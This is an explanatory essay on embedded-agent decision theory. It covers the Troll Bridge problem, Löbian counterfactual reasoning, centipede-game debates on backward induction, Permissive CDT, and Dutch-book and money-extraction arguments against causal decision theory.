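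The post therefore limits how many shares a trader can buy or sell at once, even on a proved statement. It also adds a rich trader called the enforcer, which buys shares in a safe crossing whenever their price falls below 51 cents and spends all its money before the price falls to 50.5 cents. As long as the enforcer has enough money, crossing looks better than staying, and the agent crosses. Except on the rare exploration rounds, the bridge holds, each share pays \$1, and the traders who sold the shares lose money. A proof of disaster would no longer ensure that the agent stays, so the Löbian argument fails.

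This solution is incomplete. It assumes that news of explosions doesn't systematically reach the market before news of safe crossings. It also assumes that traders who bet at bad odds against a much richer enforcer will probably never match its wealth, which the post doesn't prove. This is true in a simple game where a player with \$1 bets against a player with \$999. If the poorer player can't go into debt and never gets favourable odds, its chance of ever drawing level is at most 1 in 500. The market is more complicated because bets can remain unsettled for many rounds and the exploration is only pseudorandom.

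Even if the missing result holds, the designer has to add the enforcer at the start, which requires already knowing that crossing is worth betting on. The modified market is also not strictly a logical inductor, because a trader that increases its bets fast enough can exploit it. Its inventor says it still has all the good properties proved for logical inductors, but calls it a hack and expects the true solution not to need exploration.

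Demski has a more general objection to solutions that make an agent less ready to accept proofs. Anyone can make a guaranteed profit by betting against an agent that is slow to accept a proof, so by the usual standards of good reasoning it should accept proofs more readily. If it does, it stops crossing. Demski knows of no principle of good reasoning that would justify staying slow in this one case, and counts the problem as solved only if the agent becomes certain of whatever it has proved and still crosses.

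A commenter on *Troll Bridge* suggested that the agent could stop thinking before it finds the proof. It might treat "stop thinking about this" as one of its actions, or return to its earlier beliefs after a line of thought turns out badly. But the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop almost at once. Its beliefs would still be unreliable then, because they need time to settle, and they would give it poor grounds for deciding which thoughts to avoid.

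Going back to earlier beliefs has other problems. An agent that completely forgot the proof would repeat the same reasoning and find it again. If it marked that line of reasoning as forbidden, it might infer from the mark what it had found. Forgetting can also harm the agent. Demski imagines a predictor that rewards one action and punishes all others, but only if the agent has at some point realized this. An agent that realizes this and then forgets can still be punished, but no longer knows how to avoid it.

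### Three ways out and what they cost

One response is to drop the chicken rule, since every version of the proof uses some form of it. The agent then needs another defence against spurious proofs, and that defence can also fail on a version of Troll Bridge, as proof-length counterfactuals did.

Another response is to reject the step from proof to counterfactual. The Löbian argument applies only to an agent that would stay if it had proved that crossing was bad. An agent that still valued crossing at 10 despite such a proof would cross. It would be crossing for a good reason, so the bridge would hold. The proof's conclusion would then be false, and since PA is sound, no such proof exists.

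This response drops the requirement that counterfactuals respect proof, at least in hypothetical situations. Demski argues that any real solution must do this, because an agent whose expectations always follow what it can prove will accept the argument and refuse to cross. A commenter suggested that the troll could punish agents whose counterfactuals conflict with their proofs. Demski replied that agents who follow their proofs don't cross in any case, so no agent could get across and staying would be the right answer. It is harder to say what should govern an agent's counterfactuals if proofs don't.

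The last response is that Troll Bridge is too hard, that agents will be vulnerable to this kind of reasoning, and that, as Demski puts it, "we can't demand so much of our counterfactuals". Demski finds this more plausible than the response that the agent's belief is reasonable, and doesn't expect such situations to be common. Demski's example of one that would matter is an alien superintelligence trolling an AI that humans built. Troll Bridge is mainly useful as a test, since simple examples show what a theory of counterfactuals does even when real situations are too complicated to analyse.

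Accepting this goes beyond the usual permissive view, which excuses a bad counterfactual when the agent chooses well anyway. The probabilistic agent gives up a payoff of 10 because of its bad counterfactual, even when the worst possible outcome is a loss of only 0.000001. Anyone who excuses the agent has to argue that the situation is too rare or contrived to count, and needs a way to tell such situations from those in which a theory should have done better.

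## Whether an imagined action may count as evidence of one's own irrationality

The Troll Bridge agent stays off the bridge because it has proved that it would cross only if its reasoning had gone wrong. Gurkenglas considers this sane. In the discussion under *Troll Bridge*, Demski answers that an agent weighing an action should not assume that taking it would show the agent to be mad or foolish, a principle that underlies many complaints about bad counterfactuals. The agent can't tell whether an action is foolish until it has worked out the consequences. If it assumes foolishness from the start, its reasoning may be circular, because it may avoid the action only because the action looks foolish, when the action looks foolish only because the agent avoids it.

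Demski thinks the principle should hold "in almost every case; possibly in every case". On the strict view that it holds in every case, the agent shouldn't expect an explosion even in the version where it acts only on proofs and would stay off the bridge anyway. If the principle has exceptions, someone has to say what they are, and Troll Bridge might be one of them.

### A queen sacrifice

In Demski's chess example, you can force checkmate in four moves by moving your queen into danger. But you reject the move because you reason that only poor players put their queen in danger, so if you did it, you would be a poor player and would bungle the checkmate.

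Some invented numbers show how this could seem sensible. Suppose you play well on nine days in ten and can't tell which kind of day this is. You put your queen in danger in 1% of positions on a good day and in 20% on a bad day. If you make such a move, the probability that you are having a bad day is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.01} = \frac{0.02}{0.029} \approx 0.69.$$

If you always complete the checkmate on a good day but only one time in ten on a bad day, the sacrifice wins about 38% of the time, so a quiet move that wins 60% of the time looks better. But these frequencies cover all your dangerous queen moves, including those you made because you overlooked a threat. You have already seen the checkmate, so you need to know how often you complete a checkmate you have seen.

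Gurkenglas replied that a player with only some evidence that the sacrifice works can reasonably distrust it, because most queen sacrifices fail. Demski agreed that a rule of thumb can outweigh such evidence. He objected only to using the imagined move as a further sign that the player's later moves will be bad, especially if the case against the move depends on that inference.

Gurkenglas then described a player whose moves come from three routines with unknown voting power. One favors moving big pieces, one plays good chess, and one tries to win given what the other two are like. Moves A and B both start a plan that wins 80% of the time if the good-chess routine stays in control, but the big-piece routine would ruin the plan. Move C avoids the plan, and the good-chess routine would win 75% of the time after it. The big-piece routine gives A no support, B a little and C full support, so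 if B wins the vote, that is some evidence that the big-piece routine is strong today. The third routine should therefore support A and oppose B, although both moves start the same plan. To work this out, it has to treat an imagined move as evidence about the player.

Demski conceded that it can make sense to expect further mistakes after a dumb-looking move, and that the reasoning in Troll Bridge makes sense if it is like this. He still rejects circular reasoning, in which the move looks dumb only because bad moves would follow it, and bad moves would follow it only because it is dumb. Suppose a move wins if you play well afterwards and loses if you don't, and you have no other evidence about how you will play. Then either opinion of the move supports itself. If you think the move is good, making it is no sign of bad play, so you expect to win. If you think it is bad, making it is a sign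 of bad play, so you expect to lose. Demski had no natural example of someone who reasons this way.

The exchange suggests testing for exceptions to the principle by dropping the assumption that the action is foolish and checking whether the remaining evidence still predicts trouble. In the example with three routines it does, because how the routines tend to vote is known in advance.

### The case for the Troll Bridge agent

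The test gives different results for the two main versions of Troll Bridge. The agent that acts only on proofs has a reason for suspicion that doesn't depend on the Löbian argument, because it can't prove that crossing is safe and never knowingly takes a risk. Demski could imagine deciding that this agent is more like the sane chess player. But the probabilistic agent could cross as a calculated risk, and its only reason to be certain of an explosion is the self-fulfilling proof. Demski calls this agent's reasoning "absolutely circular".

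Another commenter defended the agent, arguing that an agent that reasons in PA can't rule out that PA is inconsistent, so it can't rule out seeing a ball stop and keep rolling at the same moment. On this view, if the agent saw this, PA would be inconsistent, and in that sense even a ball can affect whether PA is consistent, as can an agent that does something its source code implies it won't do. Demski replied that PA proves that no statement is true together with its negation. The agent can therefore be certain that the ball won't do both, while remaining unsure of PA's consistency, which is a claim about what proofs exist.

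The same commenter had a better argument. Judged from outside, if a program with this source code crosses the bridge, PA is inconsistent, so the agent is reasoning correctly about the kind of agent it is. It may do badly, but so would an agent that refused to act until it was sure its logic was consistent. That agent would never do anything, because it would be looking for a certainty that doesn't exist, though the commenter doesn't think it would be making a mistake.

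This defence establishes that "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up" is true as a material conditional, which nobody disputes. As in the five-and-ten problem, such a conditional can be true simply because the agent never takes the action. The defence doesn't show that the agent should use the conditional to decide whether to cross.

Supporters of proof-based decision theory have also told Demski that the problem is unfair. They think the agent can sensibly treat PA's consistency as depending on what it does, so its reasoning isn't bad. Demski agrees that whether Troll Bridge counts against their theory depends almost entirely on whether it is unreasonable for the agent to think this way. He thinks the troll should punish only crossings made for reasons that the theory's own supporters would call bad. The probabilistic version seems fairer by this standard, because the troll punishes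 only crossings caused by the rule for actions with probability 0. Someone who believes in maximizing expected value has no cause to call that a good reason to cross.

### What an observer should expect

Another commenter suggested that the agent is using counterfactuals that are right for an observer but not for the agent itself. An observer who knows the agent's source code and sees it start to cross should infer that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion. The agent, while deciding, should instead consider only what crossing would cause and ignore what else crossing would imply. Demski replied that this was the problem he had been trying to point out.

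The observer can safely treat the crossing as evidence about the agent because the observer's conclusion doesn't affect whether the agent crosses. When the agent draws the same conclusion, it stays off the bridge, and that makes the conclusion true. Bonanno separates the roles of observer and agent by assuming that players haven't predicted their own choices. An agent that has already found a proof about itself needs another way to separate them.

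To do that, the agent would have to know which logical connections count as causal. Gurkenglas suggested adding a causal ordering to logic, so that an agent could reject any proof that runs backwards from its action to the action's causes. Such an agent would reject the step from "I cross" to "my logic is inconsistent".

The commenters tested the proposed rule on other bridges. Suppose a bridge is safe if and only if there is a proof that it is safe. The agent might reason that if it crossed, it would have proved the bridge safe, so the bridge would be safe. The rule would forbid this reasoning, even though it seems sane. That does no harm here, because by Löb's theorem the agent can prove the bridge is safe without mentioning its own action. Now suppose the bridge is safe if and only if the agent decides to cross. Someone objected that knowing this isn't enough to justify crossing. If the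 bridge is unsafe and the agent won't cross, then "the bridge is safe if and only if I cross" is true because both halves are false, and the agent should still stay off. The agent needs to know whether the bridge's safety depends on its decision, which the truth of that sentence doesn't establish.

### The smoking lesion

Demski compares Troll Bridge to the smoking lesion, a standard objection to EDT. In this imaginary problem, smoking doesn't cause cancer. A lesion causes cancer and also makes people more likely to smoke. Suppose that smoking is worth 10 to you and cancer costs 100, that half of smokers and 5% of non-smokers have the lesion, and that 80% of people with the lesion get cancer and nobody else does. The conditional expectations are then

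$$10 - 100 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = -30 \quad \text{for smoking, and} \quad -100 \times 0.05 \times 0.8 = -4 \quad \text{for not smoking.}$$

EDT seems to recommend not smoking, although not smoking doesn't prevent cancer. CDT recommends smoking, because smoking is worth 10 whether or not you have the lesion.

| | Smoking lesion | Troll Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden fault | a lesion | inconsistent logic |
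| Action the fault leads to | smoking | crossing |
| Harm the fault causes | cancer | an explosion |
| Why the agent holds back | smoking would be evidence of the lesion | crossing would imply that its logic is inconsistent |

In both problems, the agent adds the action to its beliefs and works out what follows, as if it had observed the action rather than chosen it. Demski concludes that proof-based decision theory resembles EDT, and now considers Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion" because the usual smoking lesion problem is unsatisfactory.

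According to a well-known defence of EDT, if the lesion works by giving people a craving, you can notice the craving before you decide. Among people with equally strong cravings, smokers may have the lesion no more often than non-smokers. Smoking is then no further evidence that you have the lesion, and EDT recommends smoking. The chess player can argue similarly, having already seen the checkmate. Demski, who has defended EDT against such criticisms, says that his defences work for the chess example but not for Troll Bridge. The agent cannot learn by introspection whether PA is consistent, and once it has the proof, nothing else it learns about itself will make it less certain of an explosion.

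The link between smoking and the lesion is also a fact about other people that exists before you start deliberating, whereas the probabilistic Troll Bridge agent creates the corresponding link by being disposed to accept the proof. Someone could therefore accept EDT's answer to the lesion problem, even without the craving, and still object that the Troll Bridge agent's reasoning is circular.

### A move that no rational player would make

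Game theorists have a similar and older dispute about what one player should conclude from another's apparently irrational move. They often discuss it using Robert Rosenthal's centipede game. This three-move version uses the payoffs from Aumann's *On the Centipede Game* (1998). Ann and Bob take turns choosing whether to go out, which ends the game, or go across, which continues it.

| The game ends when | Ann gets | Bob gets |
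|---|---|---|
| Ann goes out at move 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob goes out at move 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Ann goes out at move 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Ann goes across at move 3 | 3 | 6 |

Backward induction solves the game from the end. At move 3, Ann would go out to get 4 instead of 3. Expecting this, Bob would go out at move 2 to get 4 instead of 3. Expecting that, Ann goes out at move 1 to get 2 instead of 1. Both players would have done better by reaching move 3. Kamiński (2017) recounts that backward induction was criticized in the late 1970s because of the centipede and similar games, and that experimental evidence made it even less appealing in some of these games.

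Suppose Ann goes across at move 1. If Bob thinks she will go across again at move 3 with probability $q$, his expected payoff from going across is $3(1-q) + 6q = 3 + 3q$. This is more than 4 when $q$ is above ⅓, so his choice depends on how he interprets her surprising first move.

Reinhard Selten's 1975 answer is that Ann moved by mistake, as if her hand had trembled. Every player has a small chance of making a mistake at every move, and each mistake is independent of the others. If the chance is 1%, then $q = 0.01$ whatever Ann did before. Going across is worth 3.03 to Bob, so he goes out, as backward induction recommends. Selten in effect applies Demski's principle to other people, since trembles give every move a positive probability but no mistake is evidence about the player who made it.

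The result changes if mistakes have a common cause. Suppose that 1% of Anns always go across, and the other 99% try to go out but slip 1% of the time. After Ann goes across once, the probability that she is the kind who always does so is $0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.01)$, or about 0.50. Then $q$ is about 0.51, and going across is worth about 4.5 to Bob. Binmore, in *Backward Induction and Common Knowledge*, argues that other players would be foolish to ignore such evidence of irrationality. On this view, a model of a player has to include irrational as well as rational behaviour.

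But if Ann can predict Bob's inference, her first move may not have been irrational. If Bob goes across with probability $p$, Ann can go across at move 1, go out at move 3, and expect $1 + 3p$, which is more than the 2 she gets by going out at once when $p$ is above ⅓. Her move is therefore a good one if Bob takes it as a sign of irrationality and goes across, but a mistake if he takes it as a clever move by someone who will go out at move 3, and so goes out himself. Binmore favours an equilibrium in which Ann goes out at once but Bob would go across with probability ⅓. With these payoffs, Ann expects 2 from either choice, so going across would be just as rational as going out.

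*Backwards induction in the centipede game* (1999) points out that Bob could instead doubt whether Ann believes that he is rational, or whether she believes that he believes she is rational, without doubting her rationality.

### Aumann's theorem and the replies

Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward induction outcome in games where players can see all earlier moves. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*). Aumann used "rationality" to mean that players would act rationally at every one of their moves, including moves they know they will never get to make.

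Critics objected that the proof undermines itself. It relies on what rational players would do if Ann went across, but if she did, rationality would no longer be common knowledge. Aumann rejects the objection, and his 1998 paper shows that the centipede game doesn't need the disputed assumption. It is enough that, when the game starts, the players have common knowledge that everyone will choose rationally at the moves that actually come. In the three-move game, the argument goes like this:

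1. Play can't continue past move 3, because Ann would have to choose 3 over 4.
2. If play could reach move 3, Bob would have gone across at move 2 while knowing that Ann would go out next. He would have chosen 3 over 4, so play can't reach move 3.
3. If play could reach move 2, Ann would have gone across at move 1 while knowing that Bob would go out next. She would have chosen 1 over 2, so the game ends at move 1.

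This works only if Bob learns from Ann's move. Aumann describes a case where Bob can't tell at the start whether Ann will go across and later go out, or will go out at once but plans to go across at move 3. Bob goes across. When his turn comes, he can infer that Ann will go out next, so he should have gone out himself. But if we judge him only by what he knew at the start, his choice is not irrational, and they reach move 3 even though rationality in this weaker sense is common knowledge.

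Binmore accepts that Aumann's earlier conclusion follows from its premises, but questions its use to Ann. According to Binmore, Aumann insists that the 1995 theorem doesn't cover what players would do after a departure from backward induction. Binmore replies that the theorem then can't show that Ann is right not to depart, because we judge an action by asking what would have happened if she had taken another. In *Rationality and backward induction*, Binmore (1997) adds that how to read such a counterfactual depends on context that the formal models leave out. Binmore's complaint is fair if the theorem is supposed to guide Ann's choice. An observer who knows that the assumptions hold can use the theorem to predict that she will go out, but Ann still needs to know what going across would get her.

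Stalnaker, in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, also holds that deliberation requires reasoning about situations the agent knows won't occur. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) describes a model Stalnaker built in which common knowledge of rationality does not lead to the backward induction outcome. A different game shows how this can happen. Ann moves first, Bob second and Ann third. Going out gives each player 2 at move 1, 1 at move 2, and 0 at move 3. If nobody goes out, each gets 3. The backward induction solution is to go across at every move.

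Suppose both players know that Ann will go out at move 1 and that Bob would go out at move 2. Ann's choice is rational, since going across would get her only 1. Bob's plan can also be rational. If Ann surprised him by going across, he might decide she was prone to mistakes. If he then thought she was more than two-thirds likely to go out at move 3, he would do better to go out and take 1. Ann would in fact go across at move 3. So each player would act rationally at every move, and all of this can be common knowledge at the start, yet they get 2 each instead of 3.

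Aumann would call Bob's plan irrational because he judges it by what Bob knows at the start, which is that Ann would go across at move 3. Stalnaker lets Ann's imagined move change what Bob believes. Joseph Halpern showed that both results are correct, because Aumann and Stalnaker interpret "if the players reached this move" differently. He represented the difference by adding a function that picks out, for each move, the situation that would hold if play reached it.

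Bob's suspicion in this game closely resembles Demski's circle. Going across at move 1 is a mistake for Ann only because Bob would go out next, and he would go out next only because he would treat her move as a sign of further mistakes. But this circle involves two people, so Ann can't break it by trusting herself. Under Demski's principle, she shouldn't infer that she would throw away 3 at move 3, but she should still take into account that Bob might infer it.

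In *Grappling With the Centipede*, which defends backward induction for a restricted class of games, Rabinowicz (1998) mentions the objection that a long stretch of irrational play may weaken a player's own disposition to act rationally. If Ann has gone across fifty times against her better judgement, she has good reason to expect that she will do so again. That evidence comes from moves she has actually made, so she can use it without assuming that the move she is now considering would be foolish.

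## Letting counterfactuals be subjective, and the betting argument against it

Aumann and Stalnaker disagree about what Bob should think after a move that Ann will never make, and nothing that happens in the game will show who is right. One reaction to such disputes is to stop looking for the correct answer. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski recalls that Eisenstat reacted this way to Troll Bridge, which Eisenstat presented as an argument for CDT. Demski uses "CDT" broadly, for any theory that evaluates actions with counterfactuals of its own, whether or not they follow physical causes. He resisted the argument for a long time because he thought such a theory would have to say which counterfactuals are correct, and he doubted that anyone could. He gradually realized that Eisenstat didn't think the theory had to identify correct counterfactuals.

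### A few rules, with the rest left to the agent

Demski compares this to probability theory. Its inventors set out a few rules of coherence, such as that the probabilities of rain and no rain must add up to 1. One person can give rain a probability of 0.3 and another 0.8 without either breaking a rule. The inventors would have got stuck if they had insisted on first finding the right probability for every event. On a subjective theory of counterfactuals, many different beliefs about what would happen if I did A are likewise rational, and the theorist only has to find the few rules that they must all obey.

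Demski calls the minimal version of this idea Permissive CDT. It has four features:

- The counterfactual $C(A \mid B)$ is a basic notion, which the theory doesn't define in terms of probabilities or causes.
- It obeys the axiom $C(A \mid B)\ \&\ B \to A$, the standard of truth for the action taken.
- Any further axioms are weak enough that an agent can rationally take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.
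- The agent always takes the action that looks best by its counterfactuals, with no chicken rule and no forced exploration.

An agent of this kind experiments only when it expects the information to be worth more than what it gives up to get it. Demski leaves out forced exploration because an agent that had to try everything would eventually press a button that destroys the world.

The permissive view described so far excuses some unreasonable counterfactuals. Permissive CDT goes further, since under it hardly any counterfactual is unreasonable. The agent that takes the train and values the bus at −100 has broken no rule, and neither has the agent that takes the bus because it values the train at 4, although the train is worth 10. However, adding rules is risky. Demski warns that if counterfactuals had to obey too much ordinary logic, an agent that knew its own action might again have no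 usable counterfactuals about the alternatives.

This freedom blocks the Troll Bridge proof at the inference from "PA proves that crossing yields −10" to "the agent would cross only because of a rule like the chicken rule". An agent that follows Permissive CDT can accept the proof and still value crossing at 10. It can then cross because of that value, and the troll doesn't punish crossing for that reason.

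But an agent that values crossing at −10 also obeys the axiom, and it never crosses. In the comments on the post, Demski admits that his approach only makes the definition of rationality broad enough to permit crossing. If refusing to cross is irrational, a theory of rationality should rule it out, and he has no proposal for doing so.

### A contract the agent buys and then sells back

Demski rejects Permissive CDT, and Eisenstat eventually agreed. Their main reason is a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a net loss to one side (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Dutch Book Arguments*). Demski first made the argument in *Dutch-Booking CDT* and later revised it. The revised version applies whenever an action $a$ that the agent might take has a counterfactual value, $cdt(a)$, that differs from its conditional expectation, $edt(a)$.

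For example, suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor and smaller prizes, \$1 in the small, transparent box and \$10 or nothing in the big, opaque one. The agent hasn't decided and gives a probability of 0.2 to taking only the big box. It therefore gives the same probability to the big box being full. If it holds the contents fixed, as ordinary CDT requires, taking only the big box is worth 0.2 × 10 = \$2. Its conditional expectation for the same action is \$10. A bookmaker now makes two offers.

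| When | Offer | What the contract is worth to the agent | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the choice | Pay \$1 for a contract that pays the agent's winnings minus \$2 if it takes only the big box, and nothing otherwise | 0.2 × (10 − 2) = \$1.60 | buys |
| During the choice, when considering only the big box | Sell the contract back for \$0.50 | 2 − 2 = \$0 | prefers to sell |
| During the choice, when considering both boxes | Sell the contract back for \$0.50 | \$0, since the contract pays nothing | prefers to sell |

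The agent sells whichever option it chooses, so its dealings with the bookmaker cost it \$0.50. In general, the bookmaker sells the contract for $2d$ and buys it back for $d$. The agent buys as long as

$$2d < P(a) \times |cdt(a) - edt(a)|.$$

If the counterfactual value is higher than the conditional expectation, the bookmaker reverses the contract, so that it pays $cdt(a)$ minus the agent's winnings.

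The bookmaker needs to know only the probability and the two values, which the agent also knows, and not what the agent will do. The agent observes nothing between the two offers that could justify changing its mind. Someone might say that considering an action is a bit like learning that one will take it. Demski answers that the agent sells the contract no matter what it "learns" in this way, so it shouldn't have bought it.

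Demski concludes only that an agent's counterfactuals should agree with its conditional expectations, however it arrives at them, and not that EDT is right. An agent that meets this condition won't always take only the big box. According to Demski, an agent can treat a prediction as evidence about its action only if the predictor knows something about the action that the agent doesn't. If the predictor knows no more than the agent, EDT recommends taking both boxes too.

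### How much the bets prove

The argument assumes that the agent values the contract in two different ways. Before the choice, the agent bets according to its beliefs, which link the contents of the big box to what it will do. Selling the contract back is part of the choice, so the agent then uses its counterfactuals. *A dutch book against CDT?*, by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, describes how some philosophers would remove this difference by changing the beliefs. They hold that a deliberating agent should regard its acts as evidentially independent of the past. The agent would then think the big box equally likely to be full whatever it did, so even EDT would recommend taking both boxes, and the bookmaker would have nothing to sell. But it is hard to see how an agent that knows the predictor is perfect could think this.

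The argument also assumes that buying the contract doesn't affect the choice. In the example it might, because a contract that pays \$8 is a reason to take only the big box. Demski suggests dividing the stakes by 1,000, so that they could affect only a choice between nearly equal options, though he concedes that this isn't completely convincing. He adds that people bet on elections in which they also vote. The usual betting arguments would apply to an imp on your shoulder that bet on your actions, and he asks why they wouldn't also apply to you. A critic replied that the imp never has to choose an action, so it never gets to the point of selling the contract back.

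The most damaging objection is that whatever causes the agent to take the action may also stop it from making the trades that would guarantee a loss. The agent in the earlier example would take the bus only because of a circuit fault, which has a probability of 0.01. It values the bus at 6, but its conditional expectation is −14. A contract that pays 6 minus the value of the trip is therefore worth 0.01 × 20 = 0.20 to it in advance. If it buys the contract for 0.10 and plans to take the train and sell the contract back for 0.05, it does so in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.05. In the remaining case the fault puts it on the bus, and if the fault also keeps it from selling, the contract pays 20. On average the agent then gains about 0.15, so there is no Dutch book.

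A critic raised this objection about agents that explore at random. Demski answered that such an agent may escape the loss, but CDT still advises it to sell the contract whichever action it takes, and so recommends a Dutch book. This answer works only if we judge a decision theory by its advice to agents that don't always follow it. Demski judges theories this way, and he points out that defenders of CDT do too when they use the smoking lesion against EDT.

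If the agent is certain that it won't take an action, it won't pay anything for a contract that depends on that action, so the argument doesn't apply to the case that causes the most trouble for embedded agents. Demski replies that realistic agents are rarely certain of what they will do. He also offers a weaker argument for actions with probability zero. The bookmaker pays the agent to accept a contract on the rejected action and later offers to cancel it for a fee. If we compare only taking the rejected action with the fee and taking it without, CDT prefers to pay the fee. But the agent doesn't take the rejected action, and it keeps the bookmaker's money.

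*Dutch-Booking CDT* notes that even when the argument applies, the loss shrinks with the probability of the action. If the agent in Newcomb's problem assigned a one-in-a-million probability to taking only the big box, the contract would be worth about \$0.00001 to it. Demski suggests that a theory of agents with limited computing power might let them have larger and longer-lasting errors about actions they are very unlikely to take. That would allow a modest permissive view.

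### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives a different argument, with a seller who predicts the buyer's choice in place of the bookmaker. She offers two boxes for \$1 each, and the buyer can buy one or neither. The day before, she put \$3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, so whichever box he buys contains \$3 with probability 0.25. On average, he loses \$0.25 by buying a box (0.25 × \$3 − \$1 = −\$0.25).

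EDT tells him to buy nothing. CDT, in the ordinary sense, holds the contents of the boxes fixed. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be his probabilities that she predicted he would buy the first or the second box, and $p_0$ his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. The first box contains money with probability $p_0 + p_2$ and the second with probability $p_0 + p_1$. Together these come to

$$2p_0 + p_1 + p_2 = 1 + p_0 \geq 1,$$

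so at least one box contains money with a probability of ½ or more. By CDT's calculation, buying that box earns him at least ½ × 3 − 1 = \$0.50, so CDT tells him to buy it.

To turn the expected loss into a certain one, Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier offer. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for \$0.20. The buyer can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday. He knows that he will buy a box and expects, as an outsider would, to lose \$0.25 on it. Under CDT, he should therefore pay the \$0.20, although he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

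Unlike Demski's bookmaker, this seller has to predict the buyer, but she only needs to do slightly better than chance. Suppose she is right 55% of the time and puts \$2.10 in a box instead of \$3. CDT still gives at least one box an expected profit of ½ × 2.10 − 1 = \$0.05 or more, but the buyer actually loses 1 − 0.45 × 2.10 = \$0.055 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors against people. By October 2020, it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost.

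The buyer could try to protect himself by tossing a coin to choose a box, which gains him \$0.50 on average if the seller can't predict the toss. But under CDT, a coin toss is never preferable to buying the box that looks better, and a seller who sees him take out a coin could empty both boxes. Another defence is to consider several probability distributions and judge each option by the one that is worst for it. Each box looks likely to be empty under some distribution, so the buyer declines both. This version of CDT still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

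Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, objects that Oesterheld and Conitzer apply CDT to the beliefs the buyer had before he deliberated. Schwarz prefers a version on which an option must look best at the time the buyer chooses it. If the buyer is about to buy the first box, he should expect it to be empty and prefer the second. If he is about to buy nothing, he should expect both boxes to be full. No option is stable, so he remains undecided. If the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and does better than someone who follows EDT. If she can foresee it, Schwarz thinks CDT may have no advice to give. Schwarz sees nothing wrong with paying \$0.20 on Monday if you know you are inclined to do something stupid on Tuesday.

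It is also unclear how much weight a loss of money should carry. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024), Weatherson describes a problem with several choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. He argues that for almost any two theories, there are cases where one does better on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that no theory can earn the most in every situation, since a situation could reward people for using a rival theory. But they object that the buyer could have walked away without losing anything.

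They also distinguish this from Newcomb's problem, where CDT recommends committing before the prediction to take only the big box, but recommends taking both boxes afterwards. The agent there loses its influence over the big box when the predictor makes the prediction, and nothing similar happens between Monday and Tuesday.

Permissive CDT doesn't require the buyer to make this mistake. He can adopt counterfactuals on which each box would be empty if he bought it, and decline. But the theory also has to allow the counterfactuals that lead people to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which hold the contents fixed. If he adopts those, the theory doesn't count buying as irrational.

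### The \$11 that nobody ever wins

Defenders of Permissive CDT might hope that experience will correct bad counterfactuals. Demski tests this by letting an agent face the Newcomb problem with \$1 and \$10 over and over again. The agent uses a betting market of the kind described earlier, in which traders bet on what each action would yield. Let $p$ be the market's probability that the agent takes only the big box. Two hypotheses compete:

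| Hypothesis | Value of taking only the big box | Value of taking both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Physical: the contents would stay the same | $10p$ | $1 + 10p$ |
| Logical: the prediction would match the action | 10 | 1 |

Suppose the physical hypothesis sets the market's prices. The agent nearly always takes both boxes, so $p$ is close to 0, and both hypotheses correctly predict that it will get about \$1. They disagree about what the agent would get by taking only the big box, which it rarely does. The market can learn something only on rounds when it is unsure what the agent will do.

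Suppose $p$ is ½ on one round. The physical hypothesis values taking only the big box at 5 and taking both boxes at 6. The agent takes only the big box and gets \$10, as the logical hypothesis predicted. By the axiom, the market must now value that action at 10. But the \$10 also shows that the big box was full, so the market values taking both boxes at 11, the amount that action would have yielded. The agent didn't take both boxes, so nothing it observes can contradict this value.

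As a result, a trader who believes the logical hypothesis makes no profit from being right. Suppose this trader buys one share in the value of taking only the big box, at a price of 5, and sells one share in the value of taking both, at 6. The table compares these bets with conditional bets, which the market refunds if the agent doesn't take the action.

| The agent takes | Profit from bets on counterfactuals | Profit from conditional bets |
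|---|---|---|
| only the big box | (10 − 5) + (6 − 11) = 0 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| both boxes | (0 − 5) + (6 − 1) = 0 | 6 − 1 = 5 |

The trader would grow richer with conditional bets and eventually change the agent's behaviour. But with bets on counterfactuals, every gain on the action taken comes with an equal loss on the other action, so the agent can go on taking both boxes and getting \$1 a round when it could be getting \$10.

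Demski looked for a way for the logical trader to profit and didn't find one, but he doesn't claim to have proved that the physical hypothesis can survive forever. A commenter pointed out that if two traders permanently disagree about something that no fact will settle, any price between their valuations is possible. The price the market sets may therefore determine which trader loses.

A defender of CDT can also argue that there is nothing to correct, since the big box was full and taking the small one as well would have added \$1. Eisenstat once offered another defense, that the agent might think the predictor pays \$10 when the agent takes only the big box to learn something, but nothing when it does so for the money. No experiment could refute this. Demski accepts that the agent can't learn in that situation, but he doesn't think this justifies a learning rule that protects the physical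 hypothesis in the ordinary problem.

*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) is about a different puzzle, Sleeping Beauty, in which a coin toss determines how often experimenters wake someone who can't remember earlier awakenings. The paper combines its own bets with earlier ones into a Dutch book against CDT. It suggests that CDT fails because it lets the agent's decision depend on the values of outcomes the agent knows are impossible. This explanation also fits the present case, since with a perfect predictor the agent knows that winning \$11 is impossible.

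### Treating an action as new information

If subjective counterfactuals are too free, an agent could instead give up separate counterfactuals. In what Demski calls the inferential theory, the agent reasons about an action just as it would about new information, by temporarily adding "I take this action" to what it knows and working out what follows. An agent that uses probabilities updates on the action, and an agent that reasons by proof adds the action as an axiom. Demski regards this as the central idea behind EDT. He reads Jessica Taylor's counterfactual nonrealism as combining this idea with the subjective theory.

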